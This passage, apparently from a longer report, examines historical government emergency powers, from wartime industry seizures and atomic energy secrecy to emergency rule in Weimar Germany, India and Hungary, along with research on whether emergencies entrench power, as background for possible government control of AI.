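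An emergency declaration, however, would have made many more powers available. Without one, officials had to stretch laws written to deal with foreign spies and compromised suppliers. Those laws fit the situation poorly, so Anthropic and its customers had good grounds to sue. One customer, Legion Legaltech, which has employees in Canada, challenged the Commerce letter within 11 days.

OpenAI had much less to challenge in court. It had agreed to the government's request to limit a launch, so there was no order for a judge to strike down.

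## What happened when governments took over industries in past wars?

During the two world wars, the US government took over the railroads, the telephone and telegraph systems, and dozens of factories and mines, and then gave them back. Britain returned its coal mines to their owners after the first war but nationalized them after the second. Atomic energy began as a secret US Army project, and the government still owns the weapons side.

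### The railroads, 1917–1920

By late 1917 America's private railroads couldn't handle the war traffic. Freight cars backed up at eastern ports, and antitrust law discouraged rival lines from pooling their trains. A 1916 army spending act let the president take control of transportation systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the railroads on 28 December 1917 and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge (National Constitution Center, *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*).

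Congress set the terms of the takeover three months later, in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The government could pay each railroad up to its average yearly operating income for the three years before July 1917, and kept any income above that. It also had to return each line in "substantially as good repair" as it had found it. Experienced railroad men kept running the trains but now answered to McAdoo. His agency raised wages faster than the rates it charged, and federal control cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

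The Act limited federal control to 21 months after the formal exchange of peace treaty ratifications, and its final section called it "emergency legislation" that set no future policy on railroad ownership. McAdoo asked for a five-year extension, and the railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither. The railroads went back to their owners on 1 March 1920, a date that Wilson had chosen. The Act did not require their return by then, because the Senate had refused to approve the peace treaty and so the 21 months had not begun.

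The owners got their railroads back under much heavier federal regulation. The U.S. Congress also preserved the takeover power for future wars in a clause of the *Transportation Act of 1920*. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) describes how President Truman used it to seize the railroads during a labor dispute in May 1948. The fighting in World War II had ended almost three years earlier, but without peace treaties the country was still technically at war.

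### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the government to own the telephone system for years. In June 1918 he asked Congress for the power to take it over, citing spies and the danger of a strike. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, show that supporters presented the power as a precaution. Wilson gave assurances that he would use it only if telegraph workers went on strike, and the bill's sponsor denied any plan for permanent ownership. The House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4. Wilson signed it on 16 July and ordered the takeover six days later.

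The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' employees to keep doing their jobs and reporting to the same bosses. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, became his trusted adviser. Burleson then approved installation fees, a 20 percent rise in long-distance rates and higher local rates, worth roughly $50 million in all. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid the companies just over $13 million to cover the shortfall.

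Less than three weeks after the armistice, Burleson drafted a message for Wilson to send to Congress. In the draft, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (Burleson, 1918), he warned that government control would end with the peace treaty unless Congress acted, and asked Congress to keep and buy the systems. He valued AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and suggested the government could keep leasing the properties while it paid for them.

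By the summer of 1919 he had few allies left. Customers resented the higher rates, and state regulators had fought the local increases up to the Supreme Court and lost. Unions thought they could bargain better with private owners, and the companies lobbied to get their property back. The government returned the systems at midnight on 31 July 1919, again before the United States had a peace treaty in force.

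The telephone industry was more concentrated after the government returned it to private control than before the takeover. Postmaster General Albert Burleson disliked competing telephone lines and had encouraged companies to merge. Janson and Yoo argue that he, more than AT&T president Theodore Vail, drove the company's return to monopoly.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses the history of government control over communications to argue against nationalizing AI, whether through outright ownership or equity stakes, and warns of harm to competition and innovation. The telephone takeover supports the point about competition, but it is weaker evidence about innovation because it lasted only a year and the war had already raised the price of copper, labor and capital.

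### Plants seized in the Second World War

President Franklin Roosevelt's administration seized companies during labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). From June 1943 the main legal basis was the War Labor Disputes Act, which Congress passed over Roosevelt's veto. It let the president take a plant or mine useful to the war if a strike or other labor trouble had interrupted work there. He had to return it within 60 days after production recovered. His authority to run any plant ended six months after he proclaimed the end of hostilities, and Congress could end the Act sooner by a vote of both chambers, which he couldn't veto.

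Most of these seizures changed little inside the plant. A few officers arrived with a flag and some placards, and the government often named the company's own president as its manager. Owners generally kept any profits while the government covered losses, according to Willcox and Landis, who thought this unfair to workers who had lost the right to strike. The government mainly wanted people back at work, so it had little reason to stay once they returned.

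Seizures went less smoothly when it was the owner who defied the government. Sewell Avery, the chairman of the mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to obey a federal labor board's orders or renew a union contract. Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago operations in April 1944, and two soldiers carried Avery out of his office in front of a news photographer. About 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The government left within two weeks, and Avery managed most of the company's affairs by telephone in the meantime.

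He soon defied the board again. In December the government seized Montgomery Ward operations in nine cities, and this time held them until October 1945. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government, noting that the company was mainly a retailer and did little manufacturing. An appeals court reversed that ruling, but the government returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide. Truman's lawyers reused the government's constitutional arguments in the 1952 steel case, which they lost.

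Coal mining is the clearest case of government control ending because of a legal deadline. President Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, months after Japan's surrender, and held them until his authority ran out on 30 June 1947. During that time, his administration and the miners' union agreed to create a welfare and retirement fund, which continued after the owners regained control.

### British coal, returned once and then nationalized

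Britain took control of its coal mines during the First World War under emergency regulations. It left the companies' managers in place and guaranteed the owners a level of profit. In 1919 John Sankey, the judge who chaired a royal commission on the industry, recommended nationalization. The government refused and returned the mines on 31 March 1921. The owners demanded large wage cuts and locked out miners who wouldn't accept them.

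In the Second World War, British ministers again used emergency powers to control the coal mines. From 1942 a new Ministry of Fuel and Power directed production through regional controllers, while the owners still employed the managers. A levy on coal helped support the weaker companies. This time the owners were in a poor position to ask for the mines back. In March 1945 a committee of mining engineers reported that the industry needed to merge its mines into larger units and re-equip them, which many of the companies couldn't afford to do.

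Britain's Labour Party promised public ownership in its 1945 manifesto and won by a landslide. The state took over the coal mines on 1 January 1947 and paid about £165 million for their main assets. The railways, also under wartime control, followed a year later. Wartime control had made the transition easier, but the government took ownership of the mines by passing a new law, not by prolonging an emergency. The mines stayed in public hands until 1994.

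### Atomic energy, the control that lasted

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took over very little existing industry. The Army ran it from 1942 under general wartime powers, acquired land for secret sites in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, and spent about $2 billion. Private companies built and operated most of the plants under contract. The chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

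Hanna's *History of Nationalization in the US* defines nationalization as "bringing previously privately controlled assets under public authority". Most of the atomic program doesn't fit that definition. The government had owned it from the start, so there was no previous owner to return it to when the war ended.

Congress argued mainly about which part of the government should control atomic energy. The Army backed a bill that gave officers a large role, and many of the Manhattan Project's scientists campaigned against it. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which put civilians in charge, passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 265 votes to 79. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Unlike the wartime takeover laws, it had no expiry date.

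The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the Army's plants, laboratories and staff. By law it owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly every facility capable of producing that material in quantity. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons. Companies still ran the plants day to day under contract.

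The 1946 Act also made information secret by default. Officials ordinarily have to decide to classify a document, but under the Act all data on making atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or using that material for power counted as "Restricted Data" until the Commission released it. The government read this to cover ideas that private scientists worked out on their own, which is why people call such information "born secret". Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. The rules also ended most wartime sharing with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and then started its own program.

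Secrecy protected the monopoly from competition and criticism. A company that wanted to build a power reactor couldn't lawfully learn enough to design one, and outsiders had trouble judging how well the Commission was doing its job.

The case for so much secrecy weakened in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. By 1953 American companies had formed a trade association to lobby for access, and that December President Eisenhower called for international cooperation on peaceful uses of the atom. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under license and see some restricted data. It was far more contentious than the 1946 Act, passing the House by 231 votes to 154. The government kept ownership of the reactor fuel until 1964. Congress abolished the Commission in the 1970s, after years of complaints that it was too lenient in regulating an industry it also promoted,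 but other agencies took over its work.

The secrecy rule is still in force and has been tested in court once. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

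Some commentators have applied this history to AI. OODA Loop calls the Commission a "cautionary tale against nationalization" and rejects a proposal for the federal government to own AI infrastructure that private companies would operate. The National Interest (2025) treats the 1954 revision as a model of clear central rules that encourage commercial development. Both arguments have some merit for civilian power, but the 1954 Act kept the weapons under government control, so it's a poor precedent for a state giving up the capability it values most.

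*Soft Nationalization* argues that a new Manhattan Project is an unrealistic model for government control of AI because the industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding, and predicts that officials will instead tighten control step by step. In 1946, by contrast, hardly any private investors had a stake in atomic energy.

The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule may be easier to copy for AI than government ownership. *Governing AI R&D* treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but calls such classification a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The rule could already apply to some AI models. The Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* suggests that a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb might be unlawfully communicating restricted data, even if it had only combined public sources. Officials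 could then subpoena the developer. But the rule covers only nuclear information, so Congress would need to pass a law to make AI research in general born secret.

### What separated return from retention

| Case | Owners able to resume | Legal end date | Value to the state after the war | Secrecy | Public support for keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Yes | Yes, tied to peace treaty | Moderate | Low | Mainly unions | Returned |
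| US telephones and telegraphs | Yes | Yes, tied to peace treaty | Moderate | Low | Little by 1919 | Returned |
| US plants, Second World War | Yes | Yes | Usually low | Low | Little | Returned |
| British coal, First World War | Yes | Tied to wartime powers | High | Low | Strong among miners | Returned |
| British coal, Second World War | Doubtful | Tied to wartime powers | High | Low | Strong | Nationalized by a new law |
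| US atomic energy | No previous owner | None | Very high | Very high | Strong | Kept; civilian power partly opened |

When governments returned industries to their owners, the companies still existed and had kept most of their managers and staff. Governments had left these people in place mainly because they had nobody else who could do the work, but doing so also made it easier to hand back control.

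Only the American coal mines went back to their owners because the time limit had expired, but end dates also determined which side needed Congress to pass a new law. Burleson needed one to keep the telephones, and he couldn't persuade Congress to pass it. The 1946 Act had no end date, so the companies that wanted private reactors needed a new law, and they waited eight years for it.

The two British coal cases suggest that public support can outweigh a plan to return an industry to private owners. Coal was equally valuable to the state after both wars, and there was little secrecy about the industry, but the election result and the owners' ability to modernize the mines had changed.

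Atomic energy differs from the other cases in so many ways that we can't tell from it which condition mattered most. Military value is enough to explain why the government kept the bombs. Secrecy is probably a bigger part of why it also kept civilian nuclear power for eight years, since companies that couldn't see the technology had trouble arguing that they should own it.

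## How often do emergencies end in lasting concentrations of power?

Most emergencies end without a lasting shift of power. In a minority of cases, leaders have used an emergency to take control of the state, which is much harder to undo than the wartime takeover of an industry. Germany in 1930, India in 1975 and Hungary in 2015 all had elected parliaments and functioning courts when they entered long periods of emergency rule. The German dictatorship ended only with military defeat, while voters removed the leaders of India and Hungary.

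### Germany: from budget decrees to dictatorship

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights and take the measures he considered necessary when public order was seriously endangered. The Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, could cancel any of these measures by majority vote. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 100 times, mostly against uprisings and economic chaos. On the night of Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in November 1923, he gave the army chief, Hans von Seeckt, executive power over the whole country. Seeckt gave up this power within four months.

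In July 1930, the Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees failed to restrain the president. The Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget, and President Paul von Hindenburg imposed it by decree. When the Reichstag narrowly voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, as the constitution allowed, and issued a new version before the next election. In that election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, the largest party, could have helped cancel Brüning's later decrees, but they feared that another election would strengthen the Nazis further. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees.

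In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used one of those decrees to remove the elected government of Prussia, the state that covered most of Germany and had its largest police force. The Prussian ministers could have told the police to resist, but they expected to lose to the army, so they went to court instead. Three months later, the judges left Papen in practical control.

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. When fire destroyed the Reichstag building on 27 February, no parliament was sitting to cancel an emergency decree. Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree the next day. It suspended freedom of speech and assembly, the privacy of mail and telephone calls, and protection from arbitrary arrest. It also let the national government take over the states, and it had no end date. Hindenburg could have refused to sign,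 and Hitler's conservative partners, who held most of the cabinet posts, could have objected. They feared a Communist uprising and thought they could control Hitler.

The police arrested thousands of Communists, but the Nazis still won only 44 percent of the vote on 5 March. Hitler wanted an Enabling Act that would let his cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. Passing it required the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present. The 81 Communist deputies could not attend because they were in custody or on the run, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. The Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian ally together had enough votes to block the Act, but they supported it, partly from fear and partly because Hitler had promised to respect the churches and the courts. The Act passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats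 against.

The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then Hitler had banned all other parties, and a Reichstag full of Nazis renewed it.

### India: an emergency that ended in an election

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad found that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, had broken election rules in 1971. It canceled her seat in parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her stay on as prime minister during her appeal, but opposition leaders were organizing protests to force her out. Late on 25 June she asked President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed to declare an emergency because of "internal disturbance". Ahmed could have insisted that the cabinet meet first, but he was a loyal member of her party and signed that night. By morning the police had arrested her main opponents, and officials had cut the electricity to many of Delhi's newspapers.

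Indira Gandhi's ministers learned of the emergency at a meeting around six in the morning and accepted it. Parliament had two months to approve or reject it. Gandhi's Congress party had a large majority, several opposition members were in jail, and the lower house approved it, 336 votes to 59. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that people held without trial couldn't challenge their detention while the emergency lasted. The government detained more than 100,000 people without trial and ran an often coercive campaign that sterilized about eight million people in a year.

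Parliament amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing emergency declarations, and it twice postponed the election due in March 1976. It could have postponed the election again, but in January 1977 Gandhi called one and began to release her opponents. Historians disagree about why. She may have wanted a fresh mandate, and she may have believed advisers who told her she would win, since press censorship had made it harder for her to see how unpopular she was.

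Indira Gandhi's party lost the 1977 election badly, and she lost her own seat. She ended the emergency on 21 March 1977 and resigned. The army had stayed out of politics and officials counted the votes honestly, so her defeat took effect. In 1978, the new parliament made emergencies harder to declare. Gandhi returned to office in 1980 by winning an ordinary election.

### Hungary: one emergency after another

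Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution on its own. Orbán's government had written a new constitution and filled most of the Constitutional Court with its own choices before the first of the long emergencies began in 2015.

That September, as large numbers of refugees crossed the border from Serbia, parliament passed an ordinary law creating a "state of crisis caused by mass migration". The government could declare it and renew it every six months by itself. Under it, police may send people who have entered or stayed illegally back to Serbia without examining their cases individually, according to Pester Lloyd's *UNHCR kritisiert Ungarns Verlängerung des Notstands* (2026). The government first declared the crisis in a few counties and extended it to the whole country in 2016. By the early 2020s Hungary was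 receiving only a few dozen asylum applications a year, partly because its rules made applying almost impossible, but the government kept renewing the emergency. The EU's top court ruled against the returns to Serbia in 2020 and fined Hungary €200 million in 2024. Orbán complained about the fine and continued the returns.

The pandemic led to a second emergency. On 30 March 2020 parliament let Orbán rule by decree with no end date, and made spreading false or distorted claims about the crisis punishable by up to five years in prison. Opposition parties had offered to support the law if it expired after 90 days, but Fidesz could pass it without them. Parliament ended this emergency in June 2020, but authorized another when infections rose that autumn. In May 2022, as the second pandemic emergency was about to expire, Fidesz amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in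 a neighboring country. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of its comparison of five eroding democracies points out that Hungary's states of emergency often gave Orbán broad authority unrelated to the crisis. In February 2022, for example, his government used its pandemic powers to restrict a teachers' strike. Parliament, the president and the Constitutional Court could each have objected to the decrees, but Fidesz or people it had chosen controlled all three. The other EU governments had to agree unanimously to suspend Hungary's voting rights, and Orbán always had at least one ally among them.

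Voters removed Orbán in the April 2026 election, and his successor, Péter Magyar, undid much of his system within months (Euronews, *How Péter Magyar dismantled Viktor Orbán's built-to-last regime*, 2026). But when the migration emergency was due to lapse on 7 September, Magyar's government extended it to the end of the year (Windisch, *Magyar Péter*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) objects that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist. In November, EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reported that Hungary had ended its "emergency regime". That probably means the wartime emergency, since the migration one still had six weeks to run.

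### What happens across many countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure the danger, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion with data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate the countries they study. The ratings cover things like how free elections are and how well courts and parliaments can restrain the government.

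A 75 percent increase can still leave the risk in any one year low. If 2 percent of democracies without an emergency began to erode in a given year, the figure for those with one would be 3.5 percent. The risk adds up if an emergency lasts for a decade, as Hungary's did.

The size of the estimate also depends on the researchers' choices. In a 2019 version of the work, the increase was 59 percent after they accounted for economic development, inequality and other factors. Their summary of that version, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), counts 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. With so few cases, a handful of countries can change the result considerably.

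The same summary also reports that when an emergency coincided with a serious decline, the democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases. But about four in five democracies that start to erode eventually break down, with or without an emergency, so the 86 percent figure is mostly evidence about erosion rather than emergencies. The link between erosion and breakdown may also be weakening. Panzano and Tomini note that the recent spread of democratic erosion has not produced an equal increase in breakdowns.

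*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined how often governments break their own constitutions during an emergency. It classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

They also found, surprisingly, that governments were more likely to act unlawfully where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency. The extra approval might provoke leaders to bypass parliament, or it might just add another rule they can break. The 13 percent figure doesn't measure lasting concentrations of power. A government can miss a deadline for parliamentary approval and still give up its powers a month later, whereas Hindenburg had a plausible legal basis for most of the decrees that helped destroy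 German democracy.

### Do emergencies cause the damage?

Leaders who already want to seize power have more reason to declare emergencies, so democracies under an emergency could erode more often even if the emergency itself had no effect.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 20 of 100 governments want to weaken democracy, and half of them succeed whether or not they declare an emergency. The other 80 do no harm. Ten of the 20 declare an emergency, but only eight of the 80 do. Democracy then erodes in five of the 18 countries with an emergency (28 percent) and in five of the 82 without one (6 percent). A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that emergencies make erosion more than four times as likely, although in this example they have no effect.

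Researchers can adjust for a country's income, inequality or past instability, but they can't directly observe what a leader intends. Orbán had been weakening Hungary's courts and media for five years before his first migration emergency, so some of what followed would have happened without it. Democracy ratings may also exaggerate the link between emergencies and democratic decline. If experts lower a country's score because its government is ruling by decree, the two will go together almost by definition.

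Natural disasters help test whether emergency powers themselves cause democratic decline, because no government can choose to have an earthquake. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, finds no link between natural-disaster emergencies and democratic decline, but does find one for emergencies over man-made events at home, such as unrest. If emergency powers were dangerous whoever held them, there should have been some decline after natural disasters too.

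The result fits the selection explanation, since a leader who wants more power can more easily exaggerate a riot than a flood. But political violence may also harm democracy directly by making voters more willing to accept repression, and powers to arrest opponents or censor the press may be more useful in a political crisis. Peltz's comparison can't fully separate these explanations.

The same difficulty affects claims about terrorism. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, warns that the usual claim that terrorism causes democratic decline rests on little theory or evidence. It considers three ways in which attacks might weaken a democracy, which are emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and the rise of a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively puts more weight on the last two.

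Case studies can show how an emergency helped a leader, even when statistics can't measure by how much. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, fired more than 140,000 and closed about 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority. In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that moved much of parliament's power to the president. Erdoğan let the emergency lapse in July 2018, when he no longer needed it. He had been tightening his control of the courts and media for years, but he probably couldn't have purged the civil service so quickly without the decrees.

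The Israel Democracy Institute compared Turkey, Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea, where parliament stopped an attempt at martial law in 2024. It found that emergency rule sped up the erosion of democracy in these countries. But it had picked countries where democracy was already known to have eroded, so the comparison can't tell us how often emergencies end that way. The institute itself says that the outcome isn't inevitable and that many democracies have survived emergencies.

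A dataset that counts only formal declarations of emergency would miss laws that are much like emergency measures. In 2000, for example, Venezuela's parliament passed a temporary law that transferred legislative power to President Hugo Chávez, who used it to issue 49 decrees.

### What the pandemic added

COVID-19 came close to a natural experiment, because every country faced the same virus at about the same time. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, declared a state of emergency. The rest mostly relied on public health laws and other ordinary powers.

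V-Dem's policy brief *Pandemic Backsliding* put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and gave Hungary's new law as its leading example. It was published in the first months of the pandemic, before anyone could know which governments would give their powers back. A year later, V-Dem reported that most democracies had acted responsibly, though nine had seriously violated international standards in their response and another 23 had violated them moderately. Autocracies did worse, with 55 committing serious or moderate violations.

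*This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), a study of the first wave of Covid-19, found that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. It also found that many had used executive decrees as a substitute for a state of emergency, so a country could be under emergency rule without having declared it.

*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) partly reverses their earlier finding about autocracies. It finds that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. One possible reason is that democracies had more rules to break and tried to act quickly, while autocrats could close schools and borders without declaring an emergency. If so, much of the unlawfulness came from haste. The study also links the risk to constitutions that give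 governments more permissive emergency powers, which is harder to explain by haste alone.

Most democracies had lifted their pandemic restrictions by 2022 or 2023. The governments of Britain, France and Italy had confined tens of millions of people to their homes, and they gave up that power. But the restrictions were expensive and unpopular, so leaders had good reason to drop them. An emergency power that places little burden on voters, such as a power to monitor messages or to control access to a technology, might last longer.

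### Does government shrink back after a crisis?

A country can remain a democracy and still come out of each emergency with a more powerful government. The best-known account of how this might happen is the economist Robert Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano trace similar ideas to work by Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman in 1961.

Higgs divides each crisis into five stages. Government first grows at its normal rate. It expands rapidly when the crisis hits, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks as the crisis ends, and then returns to its normal growth rate. His key claim is that government stays larger after the fourth stage than it would have been without the crisis. This is the ratchet, named after a tool that turns in only one direction.

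Suppose the logarithm of government's size follows the line *a* + *gt* before a crisis and *a* + *gt* + *r* after it, where *t* is time and *g* is the normal growth rate. There was a ratchet if *r* is greater than zero, and no lasting effect if *r* is zero. Testing for a ratchet requires comparing government's size after the crisis with the earlier trend, because normal growth alone would make government bigger ten years after a war than before it.

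Spending is the easiest thing to test. US federal spending since 1800 seems to have ratcheted up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression, but only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression appear to remain once researchers account for spending tied directly to the wars. *Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* finds a similar pattern in the wealthy countries of the OECD between 1975 and 1998. Spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and only partly fell back in good years, raising it by about 2 percent of GDP in the long run. This is decent evidence of a ratchet in budgets, but recessions aren't states of emergency, and a government can spend more on unemployment benefits without gaining any power over its opponents.

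Higgs was also concerned with government powers. His Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Government Growth*, says that although governments reversed much of their wartime expansion, the rest tended to remain in laws, official decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

A better test would be to list every power a government gained in a crisis, check which it still had 5, 10 and 20 years later, and compare the results with similar countries that had no crisis, since legislatures also give governments new powers in normal times. Nobody seems to have done this for a large set of countries, probably because it would mean reading thousands of laws in dozens of languages.

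The answer could also depend on when the researcher stopped counting. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still legally in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 provisions of law gave the president special powers in an emergency. This looked like a clear case of emergency powers outlasting the crises that prompted them. In 1978 the National Emergencies Act ended the powers that depended on those four declarations, so a researcher who looked in 1979 would have found much of the expansion reversed. But most of the underlying statutes remained for later presidents to use.

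### The case against a general ratchet

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet theory in *Accommodating emergencies* (2003). They were answering civil libertarians who wanted judges to be as strict with the government in an emergency as at any other time, partly because they thought the government would never give up powers granted in a crisis.

Posner and Vermeule's main objection to the ratchet theory is that its supporters haven't identified what lets government power rise in a crisis and then stops it from falling. If voters and legislators know that emergency powers tend to last, we should expect them to grant less power or insist on an end date. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than a series of emergencies does. They also point out that individual rights have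 expanded over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet that only increases state power.

The United States has reversed many emergency measures. In 1918 Congress made it a crime to use disloyal language about the government, then repealed the law in December 1920. The government closed the camps where it had interned Japanese Americans, and in 1988 Congress apologized and paid the survivors. Other measures remain, such as the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors still use, although courts now read it much more narrowly than they did during the First World War.

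A year later, Posner and Vermeule's *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) went further and argued that lasting change can be good. It credits the Civil War with ending slavery and the Depression with social security, and notes that countries often extend the vote during or after wars. In their view, an emergency can break up an unjust status quo that ordinary politics protects. This is a fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument. If emergencies regularly produce changes that last for generations, something makes those changes last, and it could make bad changes last too.

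Vermeule (2008) narrows the disagreement by accepting that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asking whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. On this view, a power that outlasts its crisis isn't automatically a failure. For example, nobody campaigns to remove the reinforced cockpit doors that airlines fitted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Posner and Vermeule are persuasive about countries where the opposition can still win an election. Voters there can punish a government that holds on to unpopular powers, as Indian voters punished Gandhi's. Their argument is much weaker when a government can use its emergency powers against the people who would take them away. In Germany, Hitler supplied the mechanism they say is missing by imprisoning or banning the deputies who would have voted against him. In a milder version in Hungary, the government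 that benefited from the migration emergency also decided whether to renew it. Magyar, who had campaigned against Orbán's system, also decided to keep the migration emergency.

### How common is lasting concentration?

No dataset answers this question directly, but two counts differ enough to support a rough answer. V-Dem recorded 54 serious declines of democracy over about four decades, while Bjørnskov and colleagues counted 853 emergency declarations. The counts cover different countries and years, and some of the 54 declines involved no emergency, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid rate. Still, only a small share of emergencies lead a democracy into lasting one-party or one-person rule. According to *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), at least 137 countries had an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and most of them did not become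 dictatorships as a result. For example, Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared emergencies in the Philippines in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2009, then left office when her term ended in 2010.

The danger is greatest in countries where one party already controls parliament and has weakened the courts, and in emergencies declared over political conflict. Peltz finds abuse less likely where the high court is independent and opposition parties can investigate the government. Old democracies with strong courts have rarely lost their democracy through emergencies, though they have committed serious abuses during them, such as internment.

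The United States has long belonged to that safer group. It has had at least one national emergency in force continuously since 1979, mostly for sanctions, and has kept holding elections. Goitein is less confident about the future. After Trump lost the 2020 election, she writes, aides and allies urged him to use emergency powers to stay in office, and he seriously considered a proposal to seize voting machines under IEEPA, though he didn't do it. A count of completed takeovers would leave out this episode, even though it suggests how much can depend on one person's choice.

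The biggest uncertainty is still how many of the eroding democracies would have eroded without an emergency. The true effect could be well below 75 percent, or above it if datasets miss leaders who rule by decree without declaring an emergency. Researchers know even less about smaller powers that remain in law in healthy democracies, because indexes of democracy barely register them. None of these studies includes an emergency in which a government took control of advanced AI.

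## What limits do constitutions and human rights treaties set?

A government can get emergency powers from its constitution or from ordinary laws passed by the legislature. Many constitutions contain a special emergency regime, with rules about who can start it, how long it lasts and which rights still apply. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) distinguish these two sources in *The law of the exception* and trace the constitutional one back to the dictatorship of the Roman Republic.

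When Rome faced a war or revolt that its usual officials couldn't handle, the Senate asked one of the two consuls, the highest elected officials, to name a dictator. The dictator could give orders that other officials couldn't block, but he held office for at most six months. His job was to remove the danger and leave Rome's institutions as he found them. The people who decided there was an emergency didn't normally get these powers themselves.

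The Romans used the dictatorship this way for about three centuries. In 82 BC, after winning a civil war, the general Sulla became dictator with no time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both commanded armies that could overpower anyone who tried to enforce the old rules.

Established democracies now tend to rely on statutes in emergencies and leave their constitutional emergency powers unused. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the French government declared an emergency under a 1955 statute, not under the constitution. A statute can be narrower than a constitutional regime, and courts can often test it against the constitution like any other law. But a legislature can write one without the special votes and deadlines that a constitution would require, and can leave it in force indefinitely. The DPA, the NEA and IEEPA are all statutes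 of this kind.

### Emergency clauses in four constitutions

About nine in ten national constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared 351 constitutions, including many no longer in force, on 31 features and sorted them into six groups. Emergency provisions can differ greatly between countries, as four well-known clauses show.

| | France, Article 16 | Germany, state of defense | India, Article 352 | South Africa, section 37 |
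|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | President, after consulting other office-holders | Lower house, by two-thirds, at the government's request | President, on the cabinet's written decision | President, under an Act of Parliament |
| Who confirms | Nobody | Upper house | Both houses within a month, by two-thirds of those voting | Lower house, for anything beyond 21 days |
| How long | No limit | Until both houses end it | Six months, renewable | 21 days, then up to three months at a time |
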